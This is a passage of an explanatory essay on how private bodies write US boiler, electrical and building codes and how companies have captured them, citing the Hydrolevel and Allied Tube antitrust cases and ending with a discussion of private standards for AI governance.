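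States also change the text when they adopt it. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, describes local amendments as usually stricter than the national code and warns that weaker ones can create legal liability. However, several states have recently adopted weaker requirements for houses than the national code sets.

### One revision cycle

The NFPA publishes a new edition of the code every three years. As soon as one edition is out, it invites anyone in the world to submit proposals, called public inputs, for the next. The code is too long for a single committee, so the NFPA divides it among code-making panels of specialists. More than 500 members and alternates serve on the panels and on the correlating committee that keeps their work consistent.

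The panel for each part of the code must respond to every proposal and then issue a first draft. The public comments, and the panel responds in a second draft. Members who still object can take a motion to the NFPA's annual technical meeting, where the membership votes. Steel conduit makers once packed such a meeting with supporters, which led to the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube* decision. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the NFPA's Standards Council, which issues the finished code.

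The results of the membership's votes on the 2026 edition were available by late June 2025, according to Health Facilities Management's *NFPA weekly update* (2025). Hofkin's *The Coordination Between Model Codes and Standards* reports that the Standards Council issued the code on 20 August and that it took effect on 9 September.

State officials then have to decide whether to adopt the new edition. In Minnesota, a state committee met to review it in September 2025, within weeks of its release (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025). The committee took up a cost analysis at a later meeting (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2026).

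### The dispute over arc-fault breakers

An ordinary circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows. A damaged cord or loose connection can produce an electric arc hot enough to start a fire without drawing excess current, so the breaker stays on. An arc-fault circuit interrupter is a breaker with electronics that detect the arc's irregular current and switch the circuit off.

NEMA's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupters Using Advanced Technology to Reduce Electrical Fires*, a manufacturers' account, traces the idea to people worried about house fires, who proposed for the 1993 code that ordinary breakers trip at a different point. Researchers then turned to devices that could detect the arc itself. *Electrical Fires and Arc Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection*, from the insurers' research institute IBHS, reports that the first of these came on the market in 1997. UL's research became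 the basis for a product standard, UL 1699. Dini (2001), in *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters*, reports that supporters used fire data from a large home insurer to argue for the devices.

The code-making panel accepted the requirement for the 1999 edition but delayed it until 1 January 2002. Electrical Contractor (2000) explains that the panel expected the delay to speed up work on both the devices and the UL standard. The panel was requiring a technology with almost no track record in real houses, so it started with bedrooms, where people sleep and bedding burns easily. The 2002 edition extended the rule from bedroom sockets to every bedroom outlet, including lights. By the 2023 edition, it also covered kitchens and laundry areas.

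Much of the safety case came from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. Its engineers forecast that the devices could address half of all fires in household wiring. In an average year between 1990 and 1998, such fires killed 326 people, injured 1,481 and destroyed $646 million of property. The staff forecast an extra cost of $15 to $20 a device, or $150 to $200 for a home with ten circuits. The City of Fairfax gives early prices of $75 to $160, compared with $10 to $20 for an ordinary breaker, or $550 to $1,500 extra for ten circuits. Prices later fell to $40 or $50, which reduced the extra cost to $200 to $400.

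A rule for new bedrooms also does nothing about old wiring, much as a rule for new boilers did nothing about lap seams already in use. A CPSC proposal to the panel cited the agency's 1987 study, which found that fires in this kind of wiring happened mostly in older homes. The agency therefore wanted owners to add the devices whenever they replaced an electrical panel.

The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB, 2017) also disputed the fire figures, arguing that the panel had relied largely on CPSC reports whose counts were several times higher than those in later reports. Builders have an interest in cheaper houses, but if they are right about the counts, the panel overestimated the benefit by a similar factor, whatever share of fires the devices prevent.

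Builders have a stronger case on a related device, the ground-fault interrupter, which cuts the power when current leaks to earth, possibly through a person. The 2020 code required one on outdoor air-conditioning units. Many units kept tripping their breakers when nothing was wrong, because nobody had designed the units and interrupters to work together. The NFPA postponed the requirement until September 2026 to give manufacturers time to find a fix. NAHB (2024) estimates that the 2023 edition's ground-fault and surge-protection rules add about $500 to the cost of a home, and complains that device manufacturers have a strong influence on the panel. In 1896 equipment makers could not vote on the rules. Nebraska removed many of these requirements when it adopted the 2023 code. Omaha's council tried to restore them by adopting the code unamended, but the mayor vetoed the ordinance and the council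 failed to override the veto.

Iowa went further in 2026. The Iowa General Assembly's *State and Local Government and Regulatory Matters* dropped the arc-fault requirement for one- and two-family homes and townhouses, ended the requirement for ground-fault protection on sockets serving sump pumps and refrigerators, and barred cities from adopting stricter electrical codes. The changes took effect when the governor signed the act on 2 June, less than a year after Iowa had moved to the 2023 edition.

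The legislators had written most of these exemptions to expire once the state's electrical board adopted the 2026 edition, but the board first had to publish an analysis of what the new edition would cost consumers. Three months later, the Iowa Department of Inspections, Appeals, and Licensing proposed adopting the edition in its *Notice of Intended Action* (2026). The proposal would remove the ground-fault rule for outdoor equipment but restore protection for sump pumps. It contains no arc-fault amendment, so adopting it as written would restore the arc-fault requirement for new Iowa homes.

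## How model building codes became law

English settlers brought their bans on thatched roofs and wooden chimneys to America, and building rules remained local for the next 250 years. By 1860 major fires had struck large cities from coast to coast, yet the states still had no meaningful role in fire safety, according to Building Technology, Inc.'s *Evolution of Building Regulations in the United States* (1981), a history written for the federal housing department. Insurers acted instead, as they did with boilers and wiring. Fire insurers founded the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866. In 1872, after major fires in Chicago and Boston, the Board set up a committee to study such fires and the laws meant to prevent them.

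That work led to a model building code in 1905. The final impetus was a fire in Baltimore in 1904, which burned for more than a day. The city's building code dated from 1859, according to the International Code Council. The Board's code filled 242 pages and covered both new and existing buildings. *Fire Protection History-Part 44* (Schulte, 2011) records that the Board wrote it for large cities and that a version for small towns and villages followed in 1914.

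Cities also copied each other's codes. Cleveland wrote a code in 1904, with a building department, inspectors, permits and a process for appeals. Within two years, 29 other cities had based their codes on it, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Building Code of 1904*.

### How building officials took over the drafting

The officials who enforced city codes had formed professional associations, mainly to share advice. In the 1920s they came under pressure to write codes as well. Manufacturers wanted rules that would let them sell the same products everywhere and introduce new ones. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, set up a federal committee on building codes in 1921. The next year he told Congress that conflicting and outdated codes were adding 10 to 20 per cent to building costs, according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Building Codes* (1966),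 a federal inquiry into local building rules.

Three associations eventually published model codes, and each came to dominate part of the country. The regions in the table come from FMLink's *ICC Begins Consolidation Process for Single Set of Codes*.

| Association (final name) | First model code | Where governments mostly used it |
|---|---|---|
| International Conference of Building Officials | Uniform Building Code, 1927 | West and Midwest |
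| Southern Building Code Congress International | Standard Building Code, 1945 | South |
| Building Officials and Code Administrators International | Basic Building Code, 1950 | East and Great Lakes |

Building Technology dates the southern association's founding to 1940 in one place and 1945 in another. The association later lost a copyright case against Peter Veeck, who had posted its code online.

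Once these codes were well established, the insurers stopped maintaining their own code and in 1980 gave the rights to an organisation of state building officials. Building inspectors ended up running the organisations that wrote their code, whereas boiler inspectors had gained only a seat on the engineers' committee.

The first national code came out years before the three associations merged. The associations created the International Code Council (ICC) on 9 December 1994, according to the ICC's anniversary timeline. Rafferty (2024) reports in *A Moment in Code Council History* that five subcommittees drawn from the three associations began drafting the International Building Code in 1997. They held public hearings in 1998 and 1999, and the first edition came out in 2000. The associations' members voted to combine in 2002, and the ICC began operating as a single organisation on 1 February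 2003, according to the International Code Council (2013).

No one had to use a national code. California kept the western association's 1997 code as the basis for its 2001 edition, as Plumbing & Mechanical's *California Rejects Effort to Base Building Code on International Building Code* reports.

### From adopted text to finished building

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Incorporation by reference* notes that most states and cities have adopted some edition of the International Building Code by reference, not necessarily the latest and sometimes with their own changes.

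Enforcement starts before construction. The builder applies for a permit and submits drawings, which a plans examiner checks against the code. Inspectors then visit during construction, ideally before plasterboard hides the wiring and framing. If the building passes a final inspection, the building department issues a certificate of occupancy. Without one, the owner normally may not live in the building or rent it out, which gives the department more leverage than a modest fine would.

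These officials also have to interpret the code. In a 1965 study of the Detroit area, most of the building officials and home builders interviewed thought that differences in interpretation did more to prevent uniform regulation than differences in the written rules.

Performance requirements can reduce this discretion if there is a good test. The American Society for Testing and Materials adopted a standard fire test in 1918, so a code could require a wall to resist fire for three hours without specifying the material. A manufacturer could test and sell a new kind of wall without waiting for a code change.

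But few requirements had such tests. When New York City revised its code in the 1960s, the committee proposed a compromise. Where no test existed, the code would describe one acceptable method and let an official approve others of equal quality. Architects, engineers, contractors and suppliers had long asked for flexibility, but they strongly objected to giving officials this power. At about the same time, a national research committee concluded that nobody yet knew enough to write a complete performance code.

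### Outside pressure to adopt

In a 1968 survey of almost 18,000 local governments, only 46.6 per cent had a building code, although over 80 per cent of towns and cities with more than 5,000 people had one.

Insurance ratings gave cities one reason to adopt building codes. From 1916 the National Board of Fire Underwriters published a grading schedule that scored towns on their water supply, fire department, alarms and building regulations. A better score meant lower premiums. Cities used the schedule to justify spending on fire engines and water mains, though Building Technology notes that nobody tried to find out whether lower losses or premiums repaid the cost.

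The Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule now applies the same idea to building codes and how well communities enforce them. *Building Codes and Housing* suggests using the schedule's records for data on local codes, because the last comparable national survey dates from the late 1960s to early 1970s.

Federal money had a more direct effect. In 1964 Congress required communities to adopt a housing code, which sets minimum conditions for existing homes, before they could receive urban renewal funds. Building Technology credits this requirement with the widespread adoption of housing codes. In the 1970s Congress required hospitals and nursing homes to comply with the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code to receive Medicare or Medicaid payments. The Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018 made the adoption and enforcement of current codes a factor in awarding federal grants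 for reducing future disaster damage.

### Who has the final vote

Anyone can propose a change to the International Code Council's (ICC) codes. *The Code Development Process*, published by the ICC, requires public safety officials to hold at least a third of the seats on each committee that considers proposals. A simple majority decides the committee's position. For most of the codes, only government officials vote in the final round. The ICC argues in *The code development process is open, balanced and inclusive* that these voters have no financial interest in the outcome. Engineers and manufacturers had far more formal control over the boiler code than they have over the ICC's codes.

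Industry can still try to persuade the voters. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) prepares a list of the proposals it expects to help or harm home building, according to NAHB's *Code Development*. It encourages members to share the list with their local officials and to make sure those officials are eligible to vote. It published a new list for the April 2026 hearings in Hartford.

The energy code is an exception. In March 2021 the ICC's board moved it to a process in which officials hold only a third of the seats on the committee that takes the final vote. Three-quarters of the 207 written comments opposed the change, according to ENR's *International Code Council Approves Controversial Process Change*. Home builders supported it, although it ended an arrangement that let them choose four of the old committee's 11 voting members. The American Institute of Architects opposed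 it, predicting it would serve special interests.

### Local changes that protected trades

Boiler makers could sell one design in many states, but builders faced local codes that differed from one another. The Advisory Commission counted more than 5,000 of these codes in 1966, including at least 50 in metropolitan Chicago. One maker of factory-built houses compared the rules in 12 of its markets and found that the required floor loads varied by 33 per cent. To sell one cheap model in all 12, it had to build every house to the strictest requirement.

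Model codes helped less than their wide adoption would imply, because many communities changed them. In a 1963 survey of about 1,200 communities by the home builders' association, 71 per cent based their codes on one of the four national models, which included the insurers' code, but only about a quarter followed the model strictly. In the Detroit study, 24 of 42 communities using the same model code had changed its technical rules.

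Many local rules banned methods already common elsewhere. In the 1963 survey, 62 per cent of communities prohibited studs set 24 inches apart in interior walls that carried no load, 36 per cent prohibited thin plasterboard on more closely spaced studs, and 15 per cent prohibited roof trusses set 24 inches apart.

The Advisory Commission blamed some of this on "selfish and parochial interests". In one major city, plasterers kept plasterboard out of the code until they realised that designers were switching to other materials, leaving them with less work. Plumbers in another city opposed plastic pipe. When home builders around Cleveland campaigned for a common regional code, some manufacturers and unions fought it. As early as 1923, a union representative on Hoover's plumbing committee had objected that its model code did not require a separate vent for each fixture, a requirement that would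 have meant more pipe to install.

The National Commission on Urban Problems, known as the Douglas Commission, examined the same problem soon afterwards. Shelley (2021) discusses its final report, *Building the American City*, in *Notes on Building the American City*. The commission asked for specifics before accepting a complaint about restrictive practices, and it found that contractors and producers were often responsible as well as unions. The restrictions varied by place and trade, but together they slowed the use of new materials and better methods and raised the cost of housing.

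In their defence, local governments could point out that roofs in the north have to carry more snow, that Florida has hurricanes and that California has earthquakes. Some supporters argued that a city council should be free to choose how much protection its residents get, just as it chooses the quality of its water or schools. Officials also had reason to be wary of new materials. The Advisory Commission acknowledged that a panel with two familiar facings might behave quite differently with a plastic foam core between them, and many local departments lacked the staff or equipment to judge such products.

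Climate is a weak argument for local codes, since one code can set different requirements for different zones. New York's state code already did this for snow, and Canada had a national code with regional allowances. Local choice is a better argument, but it disadvantages people elsewhere because every local variation makes houses harder to mass-produce.

It is much less clear how many of the rules existed to protect trades. The home builders who ran the 1963 survey wanted cheaper construction, and their figures show what communities banned but not why. A rule on stud spacing could have come from an inspector's caution as easily as from a lumber dealer's influence. The cases of the plasterers and plumbers are better evidence of motive, but the Advisory Commission did not name the cities involved. Better codes alone would not have transformed the industry, because buyers and builders were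 often reluctant to try new methods, and land and equipment made up much of the cost of many projects.

Similar disputes have continued under modern codes. According to Building Design+Construction's *Philadelphia plumbing code will now allow more use of plastic pipes*, Philadelphia was one of six major American cities still requiring metal pipes in residential high-rises. The city agreed to allow plastic after months of negotiation between home builders and the plumbers' union. One person in the industry estimated that the switch would cut costs by about 20 per cent.

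### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Since 1974, Florida had required every local government to have a building code, but let each one choose among four model codes and amend the one it chose. By the late 1990s, builders faced 458 different codes, according to Florida Trend's *Statewide Standard*. The South Florida Building Code, which Dade County had adopted in 1957, had a reputation as the strongest against hurricanes.

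Hurricane Andrew hit Dade County in August 1992 and destroyed thousands of homes. Insurers attributed 20 to 40 per cent of their $16.5 billion in losses to poor enforcement of the building code. The county had known about the problem since at least the 1960s, when its own appeals board asked for a permanent team to check on city inspectors and suggested that the county take over from cities that failed to improve.

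The state has given two accounts of what went wrong. The Florida Building Commission wrote that the codes were not weak, but that the system was confusing and people had trouble enforcing and complying with it. Blair (2021), in *Key Commission Milestones*, a history compiled for the same commission, concludes that the South Florida code "essentially failed" and that even the strongest local codes were inadequate. Both explanations may be partly right, since the state responded to Hurricane Andrew by raising its wind standards and licensing local inspectors.

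Replacing the whole system took much longer. Insurers left Florida or raised their rates sharply, so homeowners far from the storm had to pay for weak enforcement in Dade County. Hurricane Opal caused another wave of losses in 1995. The governor set up a study commission in July 1996, and it recommended a single state code in December 1997. The legislature passed the necessary law in May 1998.

Every major interest group in construction supported the law. Builders and designers accepted tougher penalties in exchange for rules that would no longer vary from city to city. Local governments lost their separate codes but gained the power to fine contractors and charge higher fees for repeated violations. Insurers lobbied for the law and got a seat on the new Florida Building Commission.

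The commission then based the statewide code on the southern association's 1997 edition, because the International Building Code was not yet available, and spent months working out how to fit in South Florida's stricter wind rules. The new code replaced all the local ones on 1 March 2002, nine and a half years after Andrew. In 2004 Florida switched to the International Building Code as its model, according to Claims Journal (2007).

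Cities and counties can still amend the state code, but only to make it stricter and only to deal with a local condition. Anyone who thinks an amendment fails either test can appeal to the state commission. Amendments expire when the next edition arrives, unless the commission adopts them into the state code.

The coalition behind the code did not last. USA Today reports that under Governor Rick Scott, Florida passed a law that loosened the code's tie to the international model and let the commission change the code with fewer votes. Home builders argued that the existing rules added unnecessary costs, while insurers and homeowners' associations said strict codes saved money in the long run.

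## How companies gained control of the drafting, and the rules meant to stop them

A company can turn a standards body against its competitors without changing the standard. Controlling who gets certified, or who interprets the text, may be enough. Other companies have tried to control the text itself by filling a meeting with their own voters or securing permanent seats on a committee. Companies have used all of these tactics at the three bodies that write the American boiler, electrical and building codes.

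### Who gets the stamp

The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1970) in an antitrust suit against ASME and the National Board reported that 42 states had adopted ASME's rules for power boilers and 24 had adopted its rules for other pressure vessels. Inspectors and industrial buyers relied on the ASME stamp as quick proof that a vessel met the code, and many large buyers required it in their bid specifications. When it announced the suit, the Department of Justice (1970) also said that many states required the ASME stamp or the National Board's.

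The department alleged that ASME had consistently refused to issue its stamp to manufacturers outside the United States and Canada, even if they followed the code in full. It alleged that the National Board, the association of chief boiler inspectors, also withheld its own stamp from these manufacturers and refused to register their vessels. Registration let one state readily accept a boiler that another had approved. The department said the arrangement had begun by 1949 and called it a conspiracy under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

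It also described who ran ASME's boiler committee, which had 25 members and an executive committee of nine. In 1969, seven of the nine worked for domestic manufacturers, their suppliers, or insurers that did business with the manufacturers. Most of the full committee had similar ties. The department did not say how many of the seven worked for manufacturers, which matters because foreign boilers take sales directly from manufacturers but not from insurers.

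American sales of boilers and pressure vessels exceeded $1 billion in 1967, and imports made up only a small share. That fits the allegation, but it could also be because boilers are heavy and expensive to ship.

ASME and the National Board agreed to a settlement before anyone testified, so no court ever tested the allegations. A judge entered the settlement on 11 September 1972. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment* (1972), it was neither evidence against the two organisations nor an admission by them, but it gave the department most of what it had asked for. ASME had 90 days to set up a procedure that would let qualified foreign manufacturers obtain stamps on the same terms as domestic ones. The National Board had to register foreign vessels and commission qualified inspectors wherever they lived. Both had to keep records of foreign applications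 and give written reasons for every refusal.

The judgment allowed for differences in distance, language and units of measurement, which had presumably made foreign factories harder to inspect. ASME could also require an inspector with a National Board commission to examine each foreign vessel, so opening the market did not relax the checks.

The judgment did not address who sat on the committee. The department had described the members' business ties but never asked the court to change the membership, so people from the same industries could keep writing and interpreting the code. The court's *Order Terminating Final Judgment* (2021) ended the judgment at the department's request.

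### Who answers the questions

While that suit was pending, two leaders of an ASME boiler subcommittee helped one American manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, use the code against another, Hydrolevel. Both made low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the flow of fuel when the water in a boiler falls too low, to keep the boiler from running dry or exploding. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a small company, entered it in the mid-1960s with a cutoff that included a time delay. In early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

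John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that drafted and interpreted ASME's rules for heating boilers. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was a vice-president of the Hartford company, the insurer that had passed the Brockton boiler. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in oral argument that James and other McDonnell & Miller officials met Hardin for dinner at a hotel, where they discussed how to get a useful answer out of ASME.

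They decided that McDonnell & Miller would write to ASME and ask whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME referred the letter to Hardin, as chairman of the subcommittee, and he prepared the reply. ASME sent it as an "unofficial response" on its own stationery, signed by one of its employees. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying it.

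The code required each boiler to have a cutoff placed so that it would stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. It did not mention time delays. A cutoff with a delay could presumably comply if the installer mounted it high enough for the delay to end before the water fell below that level. The rule specified a result but not a method, so somebody had to judge whether a new design would achieve that result, and in this case a friend of the competitor did.

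Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction. The relevant committee replied, but customers stayed wary. After James's part in the letter became public, Hydrolevel sued ASME, McDonnell & Miller and the Hartford company. The two companies settled, but a jury found that ASME had taken part in a conspiracy to restrain trade and awarded $3.3 million in damages, which led to a judgment of $7.5 million, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

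ASME appealed, and in May 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the non-profit society should pay for what its volunteers had done for their own employers. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five of the six, relied on apparent authority. Hardin appeared to speak for ASME, and his answer had authority because of its reputation in boiler safety. Blackmun also argued that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to supervise its volunteers as little as possible to avoid learning what they did.

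Justice Lewis Powell dissented, joined by Byron White and William Rehnquist. He warned that the majority's theory could expose many kinds of non-profit association to crippling triple damages. ASME got a new trial on the amount of damages, and the case eventually settled for $4.75 million. The Supreme Court's ruling came eleven years after the letter, and the small company waited even longer for the settlement.

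### Who turns up to vote

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel, and the National Electrical Code did not yet approve plastic conduit. Carlon, which made conduit from polyvinyl chloride (PVC), wanted the 1981 edition to allow it. The company said its conduit bent more easily than steel, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But there was a real scientific concern that PVC might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

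Carlon proposed the change in September 1978 and attached a report by Underwriters Laboratories. The code-making panel first rejected it. After more fact-finding and field demonstrations, the panel changed its mind in December 1979 and sent the proposal to the NFPA's annual meeting in Boston in May 1980. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), no single interest could hold more than a third of a panel's seats, but a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting could approve or reject a proposal. Anyone who had belonged to the NFPA for 30 days could vote.

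Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies early in 1980, and they agreed to recruit as many voters as they could. They recruited 230, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied found 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and staff from two divisions outside the electrical business. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on their recruits' memberships, registration and expenses. The appeals court attributed that sum to Allied alone, so the industry may have spent more.

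Carlon's representative had thought the rules did not allow a motion from the floor to send the proposal back to the panel. He found out in mid-April that they did, but by then it was too late to sign up new members.

At the meeting, Allied seated its recruits according to a chart and gave them boxed lunches. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. Few had the technical papers needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against plastic. After an inconclusive voice vote, the members stood to be counted and sent the proposal back by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, the proposal would have passed by 390 votes to 164. The recruits stayed in their seats until two in the morning, when the meeting approved the whole code without plastic conduit.

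Carlon appealed, and the NFPA's board found that the steel makers had circumvented its rules but not violated them. Carlon then asked for an emergency amendment, which a subcommittee of the board refused because the matter was not urgent enough.

In the lawsuit that followed, the jury accepted that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. But it found that Allied had subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

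### Why the lobbying defence failed

Allied's main defence was that it had only been lobbying. Under a doctrine named after *Noerr*, a 1961 case about a railway campaign against truckers, companies do not break antitrust law by jointly lobbying for laws that hurt their competitors, even if their publicity is deceptive. According to Justice White, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the electrical code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with only minor changes. Allied argued that persuading the NFPA was therefore the most effective way to persuade legislatures.

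The trial judge agreed and threw out the jury's verdict. The appeals court restored it, and in June 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that Allied had genuinely tried to influence governments and that its argument had some force. But he reasoned that the law doesn't protect every effective way of influencing governments, since it doesn't protect bribery.

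Brennan treated the NFPA differently from a legislature mainly because no government had given it official authority and many of the people who voted there answered only to their employers. Allied had also organised the decision itself, rather than just persuading an independent decision-maker. The NFPA's members included people who made, distributed and bought conduit, so an agreement among them to exclude a product from a standard was partly an agreement not to trade in it. Antitrust law tolerates such agreements only on the understanding that the process is non-partisan. Following the NFPA's rules did not help Allied, because an association can't make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that lack proper safeguards.

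The damages covered only part of the harm. The jury compensated Carlon for sales it lost because buyers avoided a product missing from the code, even where the law allowed it. Carlon received nothing for sales it lost because governments adopted the code, although Allied itself maintained that adoption caused most of the effect. A competitor may therefore be able to recover less of its losses as a standard becomes more firmly established in law.

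White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the ruling would frighten off the people standards bodies most needed. More than 400 private organisations were writing codes, and legislatures relied on these organisations because their members designed, made and sold the products the codes covered. A manufacturer that argued in good faith that a rival's product was dangerous might now have to defend its motives before a jury. Brennan replied that companies could still present accurate evidence and argue for it vigorously. The ruling applied where a company with a financial interest in the outcome exercised the power to decide.

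The facts of the case partly support White's concern. The fumes were a legitimate worry, and the NFPA proceeded cautiously, allowing plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987. But the steel makers' recruits never made the safety argument at the meeting, and a few qualified speakers could have made it for much less than $100,000.

Floor votes are still disputed at the NFPA. *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors*, a post by brycenesbitt on an electricians' forum, describes a dispute over thin copper-coated aluminium wire. Opponents accused one another of rigging votes and tests, and several cited the *Allied Tube* case. The Standards Council set those accusations aside but rejected the floor vote on procedural grounds. If the post is accurate, the council is now willing to overrule a meeting's vote, which the board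 was unwilling to do in 1980.

### Who has a reserved seat

The steel makers had to gather a new crowd for each vote, but the home builders' association had a more lasting arrangement with the ICC. The New York Times' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* revealed a written agreement that guaranteed the builders four of the 11 voting seats, two short of a majority, on each of two committees that approve building codes. Pro Builder's *Undisclosed ICC Agreement With NAHB Allegedly Thwarts More Stringent Building Codes* (2019) reports that critics thought the four seats were enough to block some new provisions.

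In return, the builders supported the ICC's codes, according to Green Building Advisor's *Code Writers Adopt New Rules*. That support was valuable because home builders can lobby against a model code in every state that considers adopting it. Any private body that writes model law may likewise have to offer concessions to whoever is best able to prevent adoption.

DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* dates the agreement to 2011. Compared with the 2006 edition of the ICC's energy code, the 2009 edition was 11 per cent more efficient and the 2012 edition was 37 per cent more efficient. The 2015 and 2018 editions brought improvements of only about 1 per cent. The timing supports the critics, but it doesn't prove that the seats caused the slowdown. The 2009 and 2012 editions may have used up the cheapest savings, and the builders still had to win over other committee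 members.

Late in 2019, local officials voted in large numbers for proposals to make the next energy code stricter. Builders challenged the right of many city officials to vote. The ICC let the votes stand. After further appeals, it removed several provisions, including one on wiring for electric-car chargers, because it judged them outside the code's scope.

The ICC's board then changed the procedure in 2021, taking the final vote on the energy code away from officials and reserving no seats for any interest group. An ICC spokesman told Green Building Advisor that this did not end the agreement as a whole. The builders supported the change even though they lost four seats, presumably because they feared another vote by city officials more.

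### What the safeguards would have done

Balance rules, which limit the share of a committee that one interest can fill, would have achieved little. The boiler committee of 1969 might have satisfied a rule that counted manufacturers, suppliers and insurers as separate interests. James and Hardin came from a manufacturer and an insurer, the kind of mixture that balance rules encourage. The NFPA's panel already had a one-third limit, and it approved plastic conduit. Even if the NFPA had applied the same limit to the floor vote, a single interest could have cast 261 of the 784 votes, more than the number of recruits, which was 230. A one-third limit would have taken only one of four seats from the home builders.

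Public comment would have helped most in the Hydrolevel case. If ASME had published the question and Hardin's draft answer, Hydrolevel could have objected before the salesmen had a letter to show. Public comment would have done little for foreign boiler makers, because refusing a stamp involves no draft to comment on. Carlon's proposal had already gone through a round of comments, and the recruits voted it down without speaking. Most of the written comments on the 2021 change to the energy code opposed it, but the ICC's board went ahead. Earlier disclosure of the builders' agreement would have helped more, since other groups could have contested it years before the newspaper found it.

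Carlon used every available appeal and lost, largely because a procedural appeal works only if somebody has broken the procedure. Hydrolevel got a reply to its complaint, but too late to win back its customers. The 1972 judgment required refusals to be in writing, so a foreign boiler maker who was turned down would at least have had reasons to dispute. In the energy code case, the builders used the appeals to remove stricter rules.

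Antitrust law did the most to stop companies in the first three cases, but it worked slowly. Foreign manufacturers gained access to the stamps 23 years after the exclusion began, by the government's account. The threat of triple damages also gives standards bodies a reason to supervise their volunteers. But antitrust law protects competition, and in all three cases somebody had shut out a product or a group of manufacturers. A weak energy rule doesn't shut out any house builders. It raises heating bills for future owners and tenants, who would struggle to show that anyone had restrained trade.

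If government officials had held the final vote, the steel makers' recruits would have been useless. The companies would have had to persuade the officials instead, which *Noerr* allows. Officials voted for the stricter energy code in 2019, although the ICC could then change its procedure and remove their vote. But in the boiler case, the government accused the National Board of joining ASME in excluding foreign boilers, even though the Board consisted entirely of chief inspectors, most of them state or city officials. Officials who work closely with an industry for decades may come to share its view of outsiders.

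None of the four cases involved public representatives paid by a government or foundation to take part on behalf of consumers, workers or residents. Such representatives would probably have made the most difference on the energy code, where the people who bear the cost are scattered and may not yet know which house they will buy. A paid representative could have asked why four seats belonged to the builders and taken the time to check their cost estimates. At the NFPA, a paid toxicologist might have raised the question of fumes, which the recruits ignored, but could not have outvoted them. A public member would probably not have stopped a letter that Hardin drafted himself.

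### The argument from knowledge and procedure

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) accept that companies may capture standards bodies but still prefer private standards to government regulation for governing AI. They doubt that agencies will ever match the private sector's technical knowledge, partly because companies can pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. In 1988, White made a similar argument about the electrical code.

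The conduit case supports Mueller and Yoo on expertise. The panel, whose members had technical knowledge, studied the evidence, changed its mind and approved plastic. The steel makers' recruits, few of whom had the technical papers, then tipped the vote against it. In the Hydrolevel case, however, expertise made the abuse possible. James and Hardin knew the rule and how ASME handled questions about it, and they knew that customers could not easily check the answer. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this danger and think AI's complexity makes it worse.

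They also argue that companies check one another because their interests differ. In AI, chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build applications on those models want different things. In the older cases, rivalry gave Hydrolevel and Carlon reason to sue, and they won damages, but it did not prevent the harm. Competitors can also share an interest. American boiler makers competed with one another, but they could all gain from keeping foreign makers out. AI companies with otherwise different interests might likewise agree that a safety test is too expensive.

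Mueller and Yoo mostly trust well-designed procedure. One of their suggestions is to require consensus within each group of participants instead of across the whole body. They point out that if civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants, a body can declare a consensus over their objections as long as nearly everyone else agrees and has genuinely tried to resolve the dispute. Requiring consensus within each group would prevent this and so protect the public from bad new rules, but it would also give every other group a veto, making good rules harder to pass when an industry prefers the status quo. Steel makers could have blocked plastic conduit without recruiting anyone, and home builders could have stopped any energy rule they disliked. Allied's own lawyer conceded that the lobbying defence would fail if the NFPA gave steel makers a veto.

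Their proposal to manage conflicts of interest is stronger. A rule that kept James and Hardin away from any question about a competitor of James's employer would have prevented the letter, if ASME had known who was behind it. The rule would not have stopped the steel makers, who had no need to hide their interest, or the builders, who were given seats to represent theirs.

Mueller and Yoo are right that public regulators can be captured too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. American law is stricter with private bodies in one respect, because a company can face an antitrust claim for packing a private standards meeting with its employees but not for packing a public hearing. Such a claim depends on a competitor who has lost money and can afford to sue. If AI developers agreed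 on a safety standard that was too weak, none of them would have a reason to sue. Mueller and Yoo also call for support for under-represented groups, which would at least put someone on the committee with a reason to object. Those groups would need enough money to employ people who understand the technology, and the companies they are checking set the salaries for those people.

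## Making a private text law by reference: who owns it, who can read it, which edition binds

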